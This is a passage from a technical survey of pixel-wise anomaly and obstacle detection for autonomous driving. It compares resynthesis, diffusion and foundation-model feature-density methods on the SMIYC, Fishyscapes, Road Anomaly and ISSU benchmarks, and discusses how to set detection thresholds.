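Outlier data improves every result, but EAM's large gain may also come from more varied training scenes. The version with outliers was also trained on Mapillary Vistas, a more varied collection of street scenes, while the version without them was trained only on Cityscapes. Both versions of UNO used the two collections, and real objects improved its results on the anomaly track only slightly.

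EAM's false positive rate is only 20% at a threshold that catches 90% of the unknown pixels, but 93.9% at one that catches 95% (FPR95). The rate rises so steeply because some of the remaining unknown pixels lie inside high-confidence masks for known classes, like the deer in the person mask.

Grcić and colleagues also tried replacing the ADE20K objects with random squares cut from other street scenes. The squares contain only familiar things in the wrong place. On Road Anomaly, they gave an AP of 69.7% and an FPR95 of 8.8%, almost the same as the objects' 69.4% and 7.7%. On the public Fishyscapes Lost and Found images, the objects did better, with an AP of 81.5% and an FPR95 of 4.2%, against 77.0% and 10.1% for the squares.

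## Rebuilding the image and looking for what does not match

Mask models detect unknown objects by flagging pixels that score low for every known class. Reconstruction methods instead generate a street scene from the network's labels and compare it with the photograph. If the network has labelled a mattress as road, the generated scene shows bare asphalt where the photograph shows a mattress. This comparison can run on top of an existing segmentation network without retraining it, so accuracy on known classes doesn't change.

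### From a label map back to a photograph

*Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* (Lis, Nakka and colleagues, 2019) uses three networks. An ordinary segmentation network first gives every pixel a known class. A generator, pix2pixHD, then turns the resulting label map into a realistic street image. Finally, a discrepancy network compares this image with the original and gives each pixel an anomaly score.

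Earlier methods rebuilt the photograph with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and expands it again. Lis and colleagues found that autoencoders tend to produce a lower-quality copy of the whole picture, including the unknown object. Rebuilding from a label map makes such copying much harder because, for an unknown object such as a mattress, the map records only one of the known classes and, at most, the object's outline.

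The label map also omits the colour and texture of known objects, so subtracting one image from the other doesn't work. Suppose a blue car has red, green and blue values of 30, 60 and 160, and the generator paints it white, with 220 for each. The differences add up to 410, although the label is correct. A cardboard box with the values 130, 120 and 110, rebuilt as asphalt with 110 for each, differs by only 30.

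The discrepancy network therefore compares features instead of colours. It passes both images through VGG, a network already trained on ordinary photographs, and measures how similar the two sets of features are at each position. It also receives the label map. Versions without the label map or without the rebuilt image were less accurate.

To train this network without unknown objects, the team took a correct Cityscapes label map and gave some objects a random wrong class, for example by relabelling a car as a person. The generator then drew something person-like inside the car's outline, while the photograph still showed a car. The discrepancy network learned to mark the pixels inside that outline. A real unknown object should cause a similar mismatch if the segmentation network gives it a single wrong class.

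### SynthCP and SynBoost

Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesize then Compare*, replaced the discrepancy network with a formula. Their method, SynthCP, runs the segmentation network on both the photograph and the rebuilt image. If f and g are the two feature vectors from its last layer at the same pixel, the score is the cosine distance

1 − (f · g) / (|f| |g|).

The distance is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

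The generator also reproduces some known objects badly, which causes false alarms. SynthCP therefore ignores the distance wherever the top softmax probability exceeds 0.999, and uses one minus that probability instead. On the simulated StreetHazards images, this filter lowered FPR95 from 46.0% to 28.4% and raised AP from 8.1% to 9.3%. Maximum softmax alone had an FPR95 of 33.7% and an AP of 6.6%, so rebuilding the image helped only modestly. The filter also discards the distance where the network is most confidently wrong. If the network labels a mattress as road with a probability of 0.9995, the score is 0.0005, however much the two images differ.

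Di Biase, Blum and colleagues (2021), in *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes*, observed that a segmentation network can mislabel an unknown object in three ways:

- It gives the whole object one wrong class, such as person for a bird.
- It merges the object with its background, such as a box with the road.
- It splits the object into several classes, such as person, vegetation and terrain for a dog.

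Resynthesis has trouble with split objects because the generator cannot turn a patchwork of labels into a clear image to compare. Uncertainty scores have the opposite weakness, since they are often low when the network confidently chooses one wrong class. The team's method, SynBoost, combines the two approaches by giving the discrepancy network three additional maps. One is softmax entropy. Another is the softmax distance,

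1 − highest probability + second-highest probability.

For the mattress with probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, this distance is 0.27, and for a tie between two classes it is 1. The remaining map, perceptual difference, sums the differences between the VGG features of the photograph and the rebuilt image. SynBoost uses the maps twice, first to direct the discrepancy network towards suspicious areas and then in a weighted average with the network's output.

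Di Biase and colleagues also changed the training examples. Label swaps imitate only objects with one wrong class, and they start from perfect label maps, which a vehicle never has. The researchers added the void regions of Cityscapes as anomalies, together with the labels that the segmentation network predicted there. They acknowledge that SynBoost's training data therefore now includes unknown objects.

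They tested these changes on the public Fishyscapes Lost and Found images, averaging five training runs:

| Version | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Full SynBoost | 55% | 40% |
| Without the final averaging | 58% | 66% |
| Without the uncertainty maps | 39% | 64% |
| Without the uncertainty maps or void regions | 15% | 63% |
| Resynthesis with the same segmentation network and generator | 6% | 48% |

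Void regions and uncertainty maps account for most of the rise in AP, while the final averaging mainly lowers FPR95. Void regions had harmed entropy training on Lost and Found, so comparison with a rebuilt image may make them more useful as training examples. On the hidden Fishyscapes images, SynBoost had an AP of 43.2% and an FPR95 of 15.8%, compared with 5.7% and 48.1% for resynthesis.

*Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes a highway method by Ohgushi and colleagues that similarly combines entropy with perceptual difference. The method then refines the result using superpixels, which are small groups of similar neighbouring pixels.

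### Rebuilding only the road

A generator trained on German streets draws German asphalt even when the road in the photograph has a rougher surface. Lis and colleagues avoided this problem in their road-erasing method by using inpainting, in which a network fills a gap in an image from its surroundings. Inpainting can continue an unfamiliar road texture across the gap while leaving out the obstacle.

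The method erases the road inside a square of 200 × 200 pixels and refills it using a surrounding square of 400 × 400. If the erased square covers only part of an obstacle, the inpainting network may extend the visible part and recreate the whole object. Neighbouring squares therefore overlap by 70% to make it more likely that one covers the whole obstacle. At each pixel, the method averages the overlapping results, giving more weight to squares centred nearby. An obstacle wider than 200 pixels still cannot fit inside an erased square.

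A discrepancy network then compares the original road with the refilled one. The team trained it by pasting people, vehicles, traffic lights and signs from Cityscapes onto the road as small obstacles. Pasting leaves sharp edges, so they blurred the images and added noise to keep the network from reacting to every rough surface.

They tested the parts on their own photographs of road obstacles, 105 taken in daylight and 55 in snowfall. Each cell gives AP and FPR95 in per cent.

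| Version | Daylight | Snowfall |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 84.7 / 2.3 | 55.3 / 10.8 |
| Image generated from labels instead of inpainting | 69.9 / 8.4 | 53.9 / 13.1 |
| Second copy of the photograph instead of inpainting | 81.9 / 2.8 | 31.7 / 13.7 |
| Plain pixel difference, no discrepancy network | 15.3 / 40.2 | 28.8 / 36.2 |

The discrepancy network worked almost as well in daylight when given two copies of the same photograph as when given the photograph and a version with the road inpainted. Most of its accuracy in daylight must therefore come from having learned what objects pasted on a road look like. Inpainting made a much larger difference in snow, where the scene looked least like the training images.

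The method also needs an accurate outline of the road. On the hidden Fishyscapes images, it had an FPR95 of 1.0% with the annotators' road outline but 99.1% with an outline from a segmentation network. The network's outline excluded some obstacles, and the method searches only inside the outline. Lis and colleagues argue that these misses are harmless because a vehicle drives only within the road it has recognised. Their argument holds only if the recognised road doesn't expand to include the obstacle in a later frame.

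JSR-Net (2021) and DaCUP (2023) also concentrate on the road. Laskar and colleagues describe both as methods that treat poorly rebuilt pixels as anomalies. JSR-Net combines a partial reconstruction of the image with the output of a segmentation network, while DaCUP looks for patches it cannot predict. When trained on Indian streets and scored only on the road, JSR-Net reached an AP of 85.7% on ISSU's still images and DaCUP reached 85.5%. When scored on the whole scene, their AP fell to 4.2% and 5.4%, compared with about 2.4% for random scores.

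Even a good model of the road surface cannot distinguish an unknown object from a building, because neither looks like road. Laskar and colleagues blame the lack of a built-in notion of an object, which leads such methods to flag many scattered pixels. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of known pixels, JSR-Net caught only 3.8% of unknown ones, fewer than random flagging would.

Even on the road, the good results may depend on familiar streets. *Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection on Road Scenes and Beyond* (Galesso, Schröppel and colleagues, 2024) lists an AP of 28.1% and an FPR95 of 28.9% for a Cityscapes-trained JSR-Net on SMIYC's obstacle track. Obstacle pixels are rarer there than on ISSU's roads, which also lowers AP.

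### The 2021 benchmark results

Chan and colleagues included three reconstruction methods in the original SMIYC tests. The first two result columns give AP and FPR95 in per cent. The last two columns give counts of regions on the obstacle track, with the overlap threshold τ at 0.5.

| Method | Anomaly track | Obstacle track | Missed obstacles, out of 388 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image resynthesis | 52.3 / 25.9 | 37.2 / 4.7 | 334 | 773 |
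| SynBoost | 56.4 / 61.9 | 70.3 / 3.1 | 185 | 363 |
| Road inpainting | not tested | 52.6 / 47.1 | 131 | 586 |
| Entropy maximisation | 85.5 / 15.0 | 85.1 / 0.8 | 177 | 158 |

All three had a much higher AP than maximum softmax but a lower one than entropy maximisation. Chan and colleagues think the discrepancy networks limited the performance of the reconstruction methods. SynBoost's uncertainty maps helped far more on the obstacle track than on the anomaly track, where SynBoost's FPR95 was more than twice that of plain resynthesis.

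Road inpainting missed the fewest obstacles of any method in the original tests, despite its poor FPR95. A likely explanation is that it outlines most obstacles well but gives no score to those outside its estimate of the road, as happened on Fishyscapes. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the best mask models exceed 90% AP on both tracks.

### Missed objects, false alarms and computing time

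Resynthesis can miss an unknown object that resembles the class the segmentation network assigned to it. Lis and colleagues found that when the network labelled animals as people, the generated figures could look enough like the animals that the discrepancy network missed them. It also missed a load of hay labelled as vegetation. They point out that the label map still shows something where the animal is, so the vehicle can still detect its presence. This helps little if the object is labelled as road, but the rebuilt road then usually differs more clearly from the object.

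False alarms arise when a known object looks unusual. The generator produces a typical fence or sky, so the discrepancy network flagged an odd fence and a dark sky that didn't match. It also flagged people whom the segmentation network had mislabelled. Such an alarm is useful, but it reveals a labelling error rather than an unknown object. Xia and colleagues used a version of SynthCP with a trained comparison network to predict these errors on Cityscapes.

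Small objects are difficult too. To save memory and time, SynBoost compares images at 512 × 256 pixels, a quarter of the camera image's width and height, so an obstacle 12 pixels wide shrinks to three. Di Biase and colleagues report failures on small objects, objects that blend into the background, and scenes that don't look like a city.

SynBoost took 1,514 milliseconds per image on an Nvidia 1080 Ti graphics card. A car at 50 km/h travels 21 metres in that time. The segmentation network alone took 1,256 milliseconds, and generating and comparing the images took the other 258. A version with a faster segmentation network and generator took 175 milliseconds in total, but its AP on the public Fishyscapes Lost and Found images was 36.0%, compared with 55.1% for the original.

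### Diffusion on features

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from its training examples. To detect anomalies, engineers can add noise to an input, have the model remove it, and measure how much the result differs from the original. A model trained only on known classes should restore an unknown object badly. However, removing the noise takes many sequential steps, and each step requires a lot of computation for large street images.

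Galesso and colleagues avoided generating an image. Their method, DOoD, takes features from a segmentation network, with one feature vector x for each small square of the image. It adds random noise ε:

x_t = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε,

where a lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the noise level t rises. A small network estimates the noise from x_t. If ε′ is its estimate, the anomaly score is

−(ε′ · ε) / (|ε′| |ε|).

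Suppose the added noise is (3, 4). An estimate of (6, 8) points in the same direction and scores −1, while an estimate of (4, −3) is at right angles to the noise and scores 0. A higher score means more anomalous. DOoD adds up the scores from 25 noise levels, giving more weight to the noisier ones, and averages the result with the energy score from the segmentation network's logits. The noise levels don't depend on each other, so a graphics card can process them in parallel.

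The noise estimator processes only one feature vector at a time. Most image generators use a U-Net, which also uses features from neighbouring positions. When the team tried one, it often gave high scores at the edge of an unknown object but low scores inside, apparently because the neighbouring features helped it remove the noise there too. On Road Anomaly, replacing the U-Net raised AP from 67.3% to 84.7%.

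The team also compared the direction score with full reconstruction of the features. At the best noise level for each, AP on Road Anomaly was 86.7% for the direction score and 84.6% for reconstruction. At the lowest noise level, the direction score stayed at 86.7% while reconstruction fell to 52.5%. The direction score is therefore much less sensitive to the choice of noise level, and it is also faster to compute.

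Without outlier training, DOoD reached an AP of 90.8% and an FPR95 of 8.4% on SMIYC's anomaly track. On the obstacle track, with a different segmentation network, its AP was 64.3% and its FPR95 was 2.6%. Galesso and colleagues attribute the weaker result to their coarse grid of features, which is poorly suited to small obstacles.

DOoD keeps the earlier methods' ideas of comparing features instead of colours and combining the mismatch with the classifier's uncertainty. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* keeps the comparison with an expected road, but doesn't generate an image of one. It takes the road mask from Mask2Former, fills in its outline and treats the holes as possible obstacles. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, then removes holes that contain known objects such as vehicles or pedestrians. The method misses obstacles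 that Mask2Former labels as road, because they leave no hole. Lis and colleagues tested a similar search for holes with an older segmentation network, and it reached an AP of only 13.4% on their daylight images.

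## Comparing regions with the features of known classes

DOoD flags a feature vector when a small network fails to remove noise from it. A more direct approach models the feature vectors that known classes produce and flags any vector that would be rare among them. The features usually come from a foundation model, a large network trained for general use on far more images than driving datasets contain.

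### From an image patch to a score

DINOv2, a common choice, cuts an image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels and turns each patch into a vector, which has 1,024 numbers in the large version. In self-supervised training, which uses no class labels, it learned from about 142 million images, partly by giving matching features to different crops of the same photograph. Engineers then freeze its weights so that later training doesn't change them, and the features keep distinctions that a network trained only on the Cityscapes classes might lose.

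Patches of asphalt produce similar vectors, while a mattress should produce a vector some distance away. Suppose each vector were a single number, and the values for known classes followed a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The density would be 0.40 at 0 and 0.004 at 3. The negative logarithms of these densities, 0.9 and 5.4, are the anomaly scores.

Frozen features can separate unknown objects even without a model of the known classes. *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) sorted the feature vectors of Road Anomaly images into four to six groups by similarity. In the example images, unknown objects tended to form their own group. With more groups, larger objects sometimes split into several, but they stayed separate from the known scenery.

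### PixOOD

In *PixOOD*, Vojíř, Šochman and Matas (2024) modelled the known classes with DINOv2 features, without using stand-in outliers. They argue that choosing stand-ins means assuming what an anomaly looks like.

PixOOD learns up to 1,000 representative vectors for each class to cover the variety within it. For each patch and class, it computes the distance to the nearest representative and a logit from a small classifier. It fits a bell curve to these two numbers from the class's training patches, and assumes a much broader curve for everything else. The ratio of the two densities determines the score. A score of 0.99 means that about 1% of the known training patches would look at least as unusual.

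The original version of PixOOD decides class by class. If the classifier labels a mattress as road, PixOOD compares the mattress with road patches and should find that it fits them poorly.

Vojíř, Šochman and Matas (2025) tested the parts on three image sets in *PixOOD*, an extended version of the paper. They scored only the road, and the table gives the averages.

| Version | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
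| Classifier only, maximum softmax | 73.9% | 6.9% |
| Distance only | 81.1% | 5.7% |
| Both, one representative per class | 88.1% | 3.5% |
| Both, up to 200 representatives | 94.1% | 1.8% |
| Both, up to 1,000 representatives | 94.8% | 1.6% |

These results use only the decisions for road and sidewalk. On whole scenes, PixOOD must first choose among all the classes, and a wrong choice at a border makes an ordinary patch look abnormal. The extended version therefore adds a single decision for all classes, based on the highest logit and the nearest representative of any class. On whole scenes from two of the sets, this raised average AP from 55.2% to 76.8% and lowered FPR95 from 18.3% to 7.9%. On the road alone, the single decision had an AP of 87.1% and did worse than the separate decisions for road and sidewalk.

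### Likelihood ratios

A feature can be rare because it belongs to an uncommon known class, such as bicycle. Density models can also fail more severely. Nayal, Shoeb and Güney (2024), in *A Likelihood Ratio-Based Approach to Segmenting Unknown Objects*, cite earlier experiments in which models gave images from a different dataset higher likelihoods than images from their own training set. They therefore compare two densities:

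ratio(x) = p_out(x) / p_in(x),

where p_in describes the features of known classes and p_out those of stand-in outliers. Suppose a bicycle patch and a mattress patch both have a known-class density of 0.004. If their stand-in densities are 0.001 and 0.04, the ratios are 0.25 and 10, so only the mattress looks unknown.

Their method, UEM, adds a module to a frozen segmentation network built on DINOv2 without changing its accuracy on known classes. The module has 788,000 parameters, less than 1% of the network's size, and learns both densities from Cityscapes images with COCO objects pasted in. UEM takes the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities and subtracts the network's highest known-class score.

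The team compared the ratio with each density alone on the public Fishyscapes Lost and Found images. Each cell gives AP and FPR95 as percentages.

| Backbone | Rarity among known features | Stand-in density | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 5.5 / 69.2 | 38.3 / 18.1 | 43.5 / 18.9 |
| CLIP | 13.3 / 38.7 | 35.7 / 6.1 | 55.8 / 4.1 |
| DINOv2 | 15.0 / 40.7 | 63.5 / 3.8 | 79.0 / 1.6 |

Most of UEM's improvement over rarity comes from the stand-ins, so the method depends heavily on having learned what pasted objects look like. Rarity scores can do better than the first column shows, though. With a single decision for all classes, PixOOD reached an AP of 69.4% on the same images without training on any outliers.

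The choice of features can matter more than the formula. When Nayal, Shoeb and Güney gave PEBAL a DINOv2 backbone, its AP on Road Anomaly rose from 45.1% to 93.0%, about the same as UEM's 92.9%. But on Lost and Found, PEBAL with DINOv2 reached only 51.1%, so the ratio appears to help more with small obstacles. Shoeb and colleagues also found, in their method for whole segments, that a ratio between obstacle and free-road densities separated obstacles from free road better than either density alone.

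A classifier can also provide the ratio directly. If it is trained on equal numbers of known and stand-in patches and assigns a patch a probability p of being a stand-in, the ratio is p / (1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 gives a ratio of 4. But an ordinary classifier may be overconfident about unfamiliar features.

*Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* addresses this with a method called ULRE. Like Prior2Former, it estimates the amount of evidence for each answer, and its score is

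(evidence for unknown + 1) / (evidence for known + 1).

With evidence of 9 and 0, the score is 10. With evidence of only 0.09 and 0.01, it is 1.08, whereas dividing the two amounts without adding 1 would give 9. An object that resembles neither the known classes nor the pasted objects may therefore score close to 1. Such a score can still be enough to flag the object, because clearly known patches should score well below 1.

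Compared with an ordinary classifier on the same DINOv2 features, ULRE raised average AP over five test sets from 87.4% to 90.9% and lowered FPR95 from 4.4% to 2.5%. The gain was largest on Lost and Found images without known classes, where AP rose from 73.7% to 80.9% and FPR95 fell from 6.6% to 1.2%. The boxes and pallets in these images differ considerably from the COCO objects used in training, so this gain supports estimating evidence.

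### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow learns the density of known features by transforming them into a simple bell curve. The transformation is reversible, so each feature vector x has exactly one output z. The change-of-variables formula gives the density of x:

log p(x) = log q(z) + log |det(∂z/∂x)|,

where q is the density of the bell curve. The last term measures how much the flow stretches the space around x. For a single number, suppose the flow doubles every value, so that x = 0.5 becomes z = 1. The bell curve has a density of 0.24 at 1. The original values were packed twice as closely, so the density at x is 2 × 0.24, or 0.48. Without the stretching term, a flow could make every feature look common by squeezing them all into the middle of the curve.

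Lee, Leveugle and colleagues (2024) found in *FlowCLAS* that a flow trained only on known features didn't separate unknown objects well. They argue that such flows tend to respond to local patterns instead of whole objects. Their method pastes COCO objects into street scenes and adds a contrastive loss, which pulls the outputs for known patches together and pushes those for pasted patches away. With the base version of DINOv2, this loss raised AP on Road Anomaly from 57.8% to 88.4% and lowered FPR95 from 23.7% to 5.5%. At test time, FlowCLAS scores a patch by its density on the bell curve, without the stretching term.

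### SAFe

*SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) returns to training without outliers. It uses two frozen networks pretrained with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. One is a vision transformer, which relates every patch to the whole image, and the other is ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that preserves more local detail. They provide three feature maps, two with a vector for every 16 × 16 block of pixels and one with a vector for every 32 × 32 block.

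Each map has its own flow, which takes the class as an extra input and learns a separate bell curve for each class, such as road or car. The class of a test patch isn't known, so SAFe adds up the densities for all classes, weighted by how common each class is in the training images. It then puts the results from the three maps on a common scale, adds them and reverses the sign, so that rare features score high.

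The table gives average AP and FPR95 on Road Anomaly and the two public Fishyscapes sets, before any correction with masks.

| Features | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet labels | 51.9% | 17.7% |
| ConvNeXt with DINOv3, flow without class input | 58.0% | 8.8% |
| ConvNeXt with DINOv3 | 68.7% | 7.8% |
| Transformer with DINOv2 | 74.3% | 8.8% |
| Transformer with DINOv3 | 77.5% | 3.4% |
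| All three DINOv3 maps | 82.5% | 3.4% |

Self-supervised pretraining and the class input each improve AP by a large margin. Combining the maps adds another five points but doesn't lower FPR95.

The flows score each location separately, so scores can vary within a single object. SAFe corrects this with SAM 3. This successor to SAM 2 can outline regions from points or words. SAFe prompts it with a grid of points to get masks for the whole image, then gives each mask the average score of its pixels. If three equal parts of a crate score 2, 8 and 8, the whole crate gets 6. Where masks overlap, each pixel gets an average of their scores, weighted by how strongly it belongs to each mask.

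Averaging can also spread a false alarm over a whole region. SAFe therefore prompts SAM 3 with the words "road", "sidewalk", "terrain", "vegetation" and "sky", and gives every pixel in the resulting masks the lowest score in the image. The SAFe paper also applies both steps to PixOOD and to the mask method UNO. These are the results on the public Fishyscapes Lost and Found images, as AP and FPR95 in per cent.

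| Method | Without SAM 3 | With averaging | With averaging and suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFe | 60.4 / 2.5 | 77.2 / 6.7 | 81.3 / 11.0 |
| PixOOD | 40.6 / 8.9 | 66.5 / 13.0 | 73.1 / 5.2 |
| UNO | 81.8 / 1.3 | 88.7 / 2.7 | 89.1 / 1.1 |

Both steps raise SAFe's AP, but together they more than quadruple its FPR95. Delić and colleagues think the higher AP makes up for this, but that many extra false alarms at high recall may be unacceptable in a vehicle.

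Suppression only lowers scores, so it can raise FPR95 only if some obstacle pixels lie inside the suppressed masks. SAM 3's road masks probably included a few obstacles. The same step lowered FPR95 for PixOOD and UNO, perhaps because their scores for the remaining obstacle pixels were high enough to keep the threshold from falling much. On Road Anomaly, where unknown objects are generally larger, the two steps raised SAFe's AP from 89.7% to 93.7% and lowered its FPR95 from 7.6% to 5.8%.

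With both steps, SAFe reached an AP of 95.5% on SMIYC's obstacle track, but it takes 7.7 seconds per image, mostly because of SAM 3.

### Small objects in coarse patches

A distant obstacle six pixels wide and high covers only 14% of a 16 × 16 patch and less than 4% of a 32 × 32 one, so the patch's feature vector may describe mostly asphalt. Conversely, patches on the border between two known classes may look rare at test time. PixOOD and SAFe train only on patches in which one class covers more than 90% of the pixels, so their models of the known classes leave out most of these border patches.

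PixOOD reduces the problem by interpolating between feature vectors before scoring them. A grid seven times finer raised average AP on the road from 92.1% to 94.8%, and doubling the resolution gave most of that gain. The finest grid also increased the time per large image from 1.2 to 4.7 seconds. Interpolation can place an obstacle's outline more accurately, but it can't recover an obstacle that isn't represented in the original vectors.

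Methods that use coarse patches can still do well on small obstacles, as results on the obstacle track show. Vojíř and colleagues found that PixOOD detected some thin structures on Indian roads that mask models missed completely. But they also list small objects, holes in large objects and false alarms in cluttered scenes among its failures.

### What "unknown" means after pretraining

A foundation model may have processed thousands of pictures of deer and mattresses before an engineer uses it to detect them as unknown. In these methods, "unknown" therefore means outside the known classes used to model normal features, not necessarily new to the network. Hiding the test labels doesn't prevent overlap between the pretraining and test data, because both could even contain the same web photographs.

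This prior exposure is useful for driving because a network that has learned to distinguish deer from people is more likely to give a deer its own features. But success on deer is weak evidence that the method will work on an object that was rare or absent in pretraining. That object's features might be far from those of every known class, or they might resemble those of road.

Lee and colleagues' results suggest that pretraining matters a great deal. On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, FlowCLAS had an AP of 15.0% with an older DINO model trained on ImageNet and 81.0% with DINOv2, which has nearly the same architecture but was trained on far more varied images. They attribute the gap to the data, although DINOv2 also changed the training method. Varied training data can't be essential in every case, because a Swin-L backbone trained only on ImageNet reached 84.5%, though its FPR95 was much higher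 than DINOv2's (12.2% against 1.9%).

*Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that DINOv2 performs poorly on some categories, possibly because they were rare in its pretraining images. Its tests used whole-image classification and did not involve driving. A stricter driving test would compare results on unknown objects that were common in pretraining with results on those that were rare or absent.

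Feature methods can also give results that conflict with the class-based definition of an unknown object. PixOOD flags a convertible with a see-through roof as unknown, although it is a car, because few training patches look like it. ULRE can fail to flag tyres and parts of trailers as unknown because similar parts appear on known vehicles.

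## Setting a threshold that holds on unfamiliar roads

Every image method so far gives each pixel a score, which a vehicle can use only with a threshold. Engineers must choose that threshold before the vehicle reaches the roads where it will drive. FPR95 doesn't test this choice, because evaluators set its threshold afterwards from the labels of the test images. Good benchmark results therefore don't show how well a fixed threshold will work on new asphalt, at night or with a different camera.

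### SMIYC results in 2026

The best SMIYC results are now close to the maximum. The table gives AP and FPR95 in per cent, as listed by Delić and colleagues and by Mu and colleagues.

| Method | Anomaly track | Obstacle track |
|---|---|---|
| LARAD | 96.6 / 2.5 | 90.6 / 0.07 |
| UNO | 96.3 / 2.0 | 93.2 / 0.2 |
| SAFe | 95.9 / 4.1 | 95.5 / 0.04 |
| UEM | 95.6 / 4.7 | 94.4 / 0.1 |
| RbA | 94.5 / 4.6 | 95.1 / 0.1 |
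| PixOOD | 68.9 / 54.3 | 88.9 / 0.3 |

SAFe leads on obstacles. On the anomaly track, LARAD has the highest AP and UNO has the lowest FPR95. The RbA figures are better than those in its original paper, probably because they come from a later submission.

SAFe's FPR95 of 0.04% is a twentieth of the best obstacle result from 2021. In the earlier two-megapixel example, that rate gives a precision of 88%. But the 0.3-point gap between LARAD and UNO is too small a basis for choosing between them, because the anomaly track has only 100 images and the outline of one very large object could account for much of the difference.

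### The same methods on Indian roads

Tests on ISSU show how much these methods depend on familiar streets. Laskar and colleagues trained each method once on Indian roads and once on Cityscapes, then tested both versions on the same Indian images. Delić and colleagues later added SAFe to the comparison. Each cell gives AP and FPR95 in per cent. PEBAL, RbA, EAM and UNO used outlier data, and PEBAL ran on a mask network.

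| Method | Still images, whole scene, trained in India | Still images, whole scene, trained on Cityscapes | Video, road only, trained in India | Video, road only, trained on Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSR-Net | 4.2 / 56.1 | 3.6 / 55.7 | 52.1 / 26.5 | 25.5 / 41.6 |
| PEBAL | 64.5 / 4.4 | 48.3 / 64.9 | 48.9 / 23.8 | 29.4 / 67.1 |
| RbA | 79.1 / 3.9 | 56.4 / 80.7 | 57.2 / 33.7 | 37.9 / 87.9 |
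| EAM | 76.8 / 4.2 | 54.5 / 95.4 | 62.1 / 96.2 | 43.0 / 98.3 |
| UNO | 71.4 / 3.0 | 55.5 / 92.9 | 56.1 / 92.3 | 49.1 / 90.5 |
| PixOOD | 20.3 / 39.4 | 11.4 / 73.7 | 83.1 / 10.1 | 84.3 / 10.8 |
| SAFe | 58.8 / 17.7 | 32.1 / 16.9 | 87.4 / 4.4 | 85.8 / 4.8 |

On still images, training on Cityscapes instead of Indian roads raised RbA's FPR95 from 3.9% to 80.7% and UNO's from 3.0% to 92.9%. The two training sets are similar in size, with 2,975 and 3,436 images, so the unfamiliar streets are the likely cause. The video frames also come from a different camera, a consumer dashcam. On these frames, EAM and UNO had an FPR95 above 90% even after training on Indian roads.

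The results for PixOOD and SAFe hardly changed on the road. Laskar and colleagues point out that road surfaces look much alike in the two countries. Foundation model features probably help too, because the mask methods did far worse on the same roads. SAFe also uses larger networks and a correction with SAM 3, so the table can't show how much its density model contributes.

Neither method handles the whole scene well. When trained on Cityscapes, SAFe had the lowest FPR95 on still images, 16.9%, but at that rate it flags about one known pixel in six. These images contain so few unknown pixels that only about 12% of the flagged pixels would belong to unknown objects.

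de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, measured the same contrast on Lost and Found. Their smaller version of PixOOD had an AP of 87.5% on the road and 0.2% on the full image, while its FPR95 rose from 1.8% to 70.5%. The full-image test is probably too harsh, because the original labels leave out everything beside the road, so a real unknown object there, such as a bin, would count as a false alarm.

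### Why FPR95 can approach 90% while AP stays moderate

FPR95 depends on the hardest 5% of unknown pixels. Suppose a test set has 2,000 unknown and 98,000 known pixels. A method scores 1,880 of the unknown pixels (94%) and 500 of the known ones above 0.9. The other 120 unknown pixels lie on a crate that the network confidently labels as road, and they score 0.1. Detecting 95% of the unknown pixels therefore requires lowering the threshold to 0.1. Since 85% of the known pixels score at least that much, FPR95 is 85%.

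Catching 95% of the unknown pixels requires lowering the threshold to 0.1, which also flags 83,300 known pixels, so FPR95 is 85%. AP is still about 74%, because precision stays near 79% until recall reaches 94%. If 20 more unknown pixels scored above 0.9, FPR95 would drop to about 0.5%.

Something similar happens on ISSU. When Laskar and colleagues tested models trained on Cityscapes, RbA and UNO detected about 80% of the unknown pixels at a false positive rate of 15% or less. Lowering the threshold further brought almost no improvement until it reached the scores of ordinary scenery. In the example images, the methods missed some objects partly or completely.

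An engineer would therefore be unlikely to choose the FPR95 threshold for UNO. On the still images, UNO's mean IoU for known classes was 68.1% without rejection. At the FPR95 threshold, which caught 95% of unknown pixels, open-IoU was only 12.0% because UNO rejected most of the scene. At the threshold that flagged 5% of known pixels as unknown, open-IoU was 65.6%, but UNO missed 21% of the unknown pixels.

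AP can also fall only slightly in poor weather or low light while FPR95 rises sharply. When trained on images from India, RbA had an AP of 79.6% on daytime still images and 75.4% on those taken at night, at dawn, in rain or in fog, but its FPR95 rose from 3.4% to 74.4%.

### Validation roads and a false-alarm budget

A threshold may fail to transfer even when FPR95 is stable. AP and FPR95 depend only on how pixels are ranked, so they stay the same if every score rises by the same amount, but a fixed threshold then flags more pixels. Suppose the scores of known pixels follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 flags 0.13% of them. If rough asphalt raises every score by 0.1, the same threshold flags 2.3%, about 17 times as many.

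Object detectors have the same problem. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes two studies that tuned a threshold for each class on familiar images and applied it to changed conditions. In one, most of the detector's errors were missed objects. In the other, correcting the confidence scores made them more reliable in fog, but the detector still located objects less accurately. Neither approach guarantees a maximum miss rate in the new conditions.

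Engineers therefore need validation roads that differ from the training roads in the ways that the vehicle's future roads may. They should keep a third group of roads for the final test. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* lists only 10 anomaly images and 30 obstacle images in the public SMIYC validation sets, which is far too few to set a threshold for driving.

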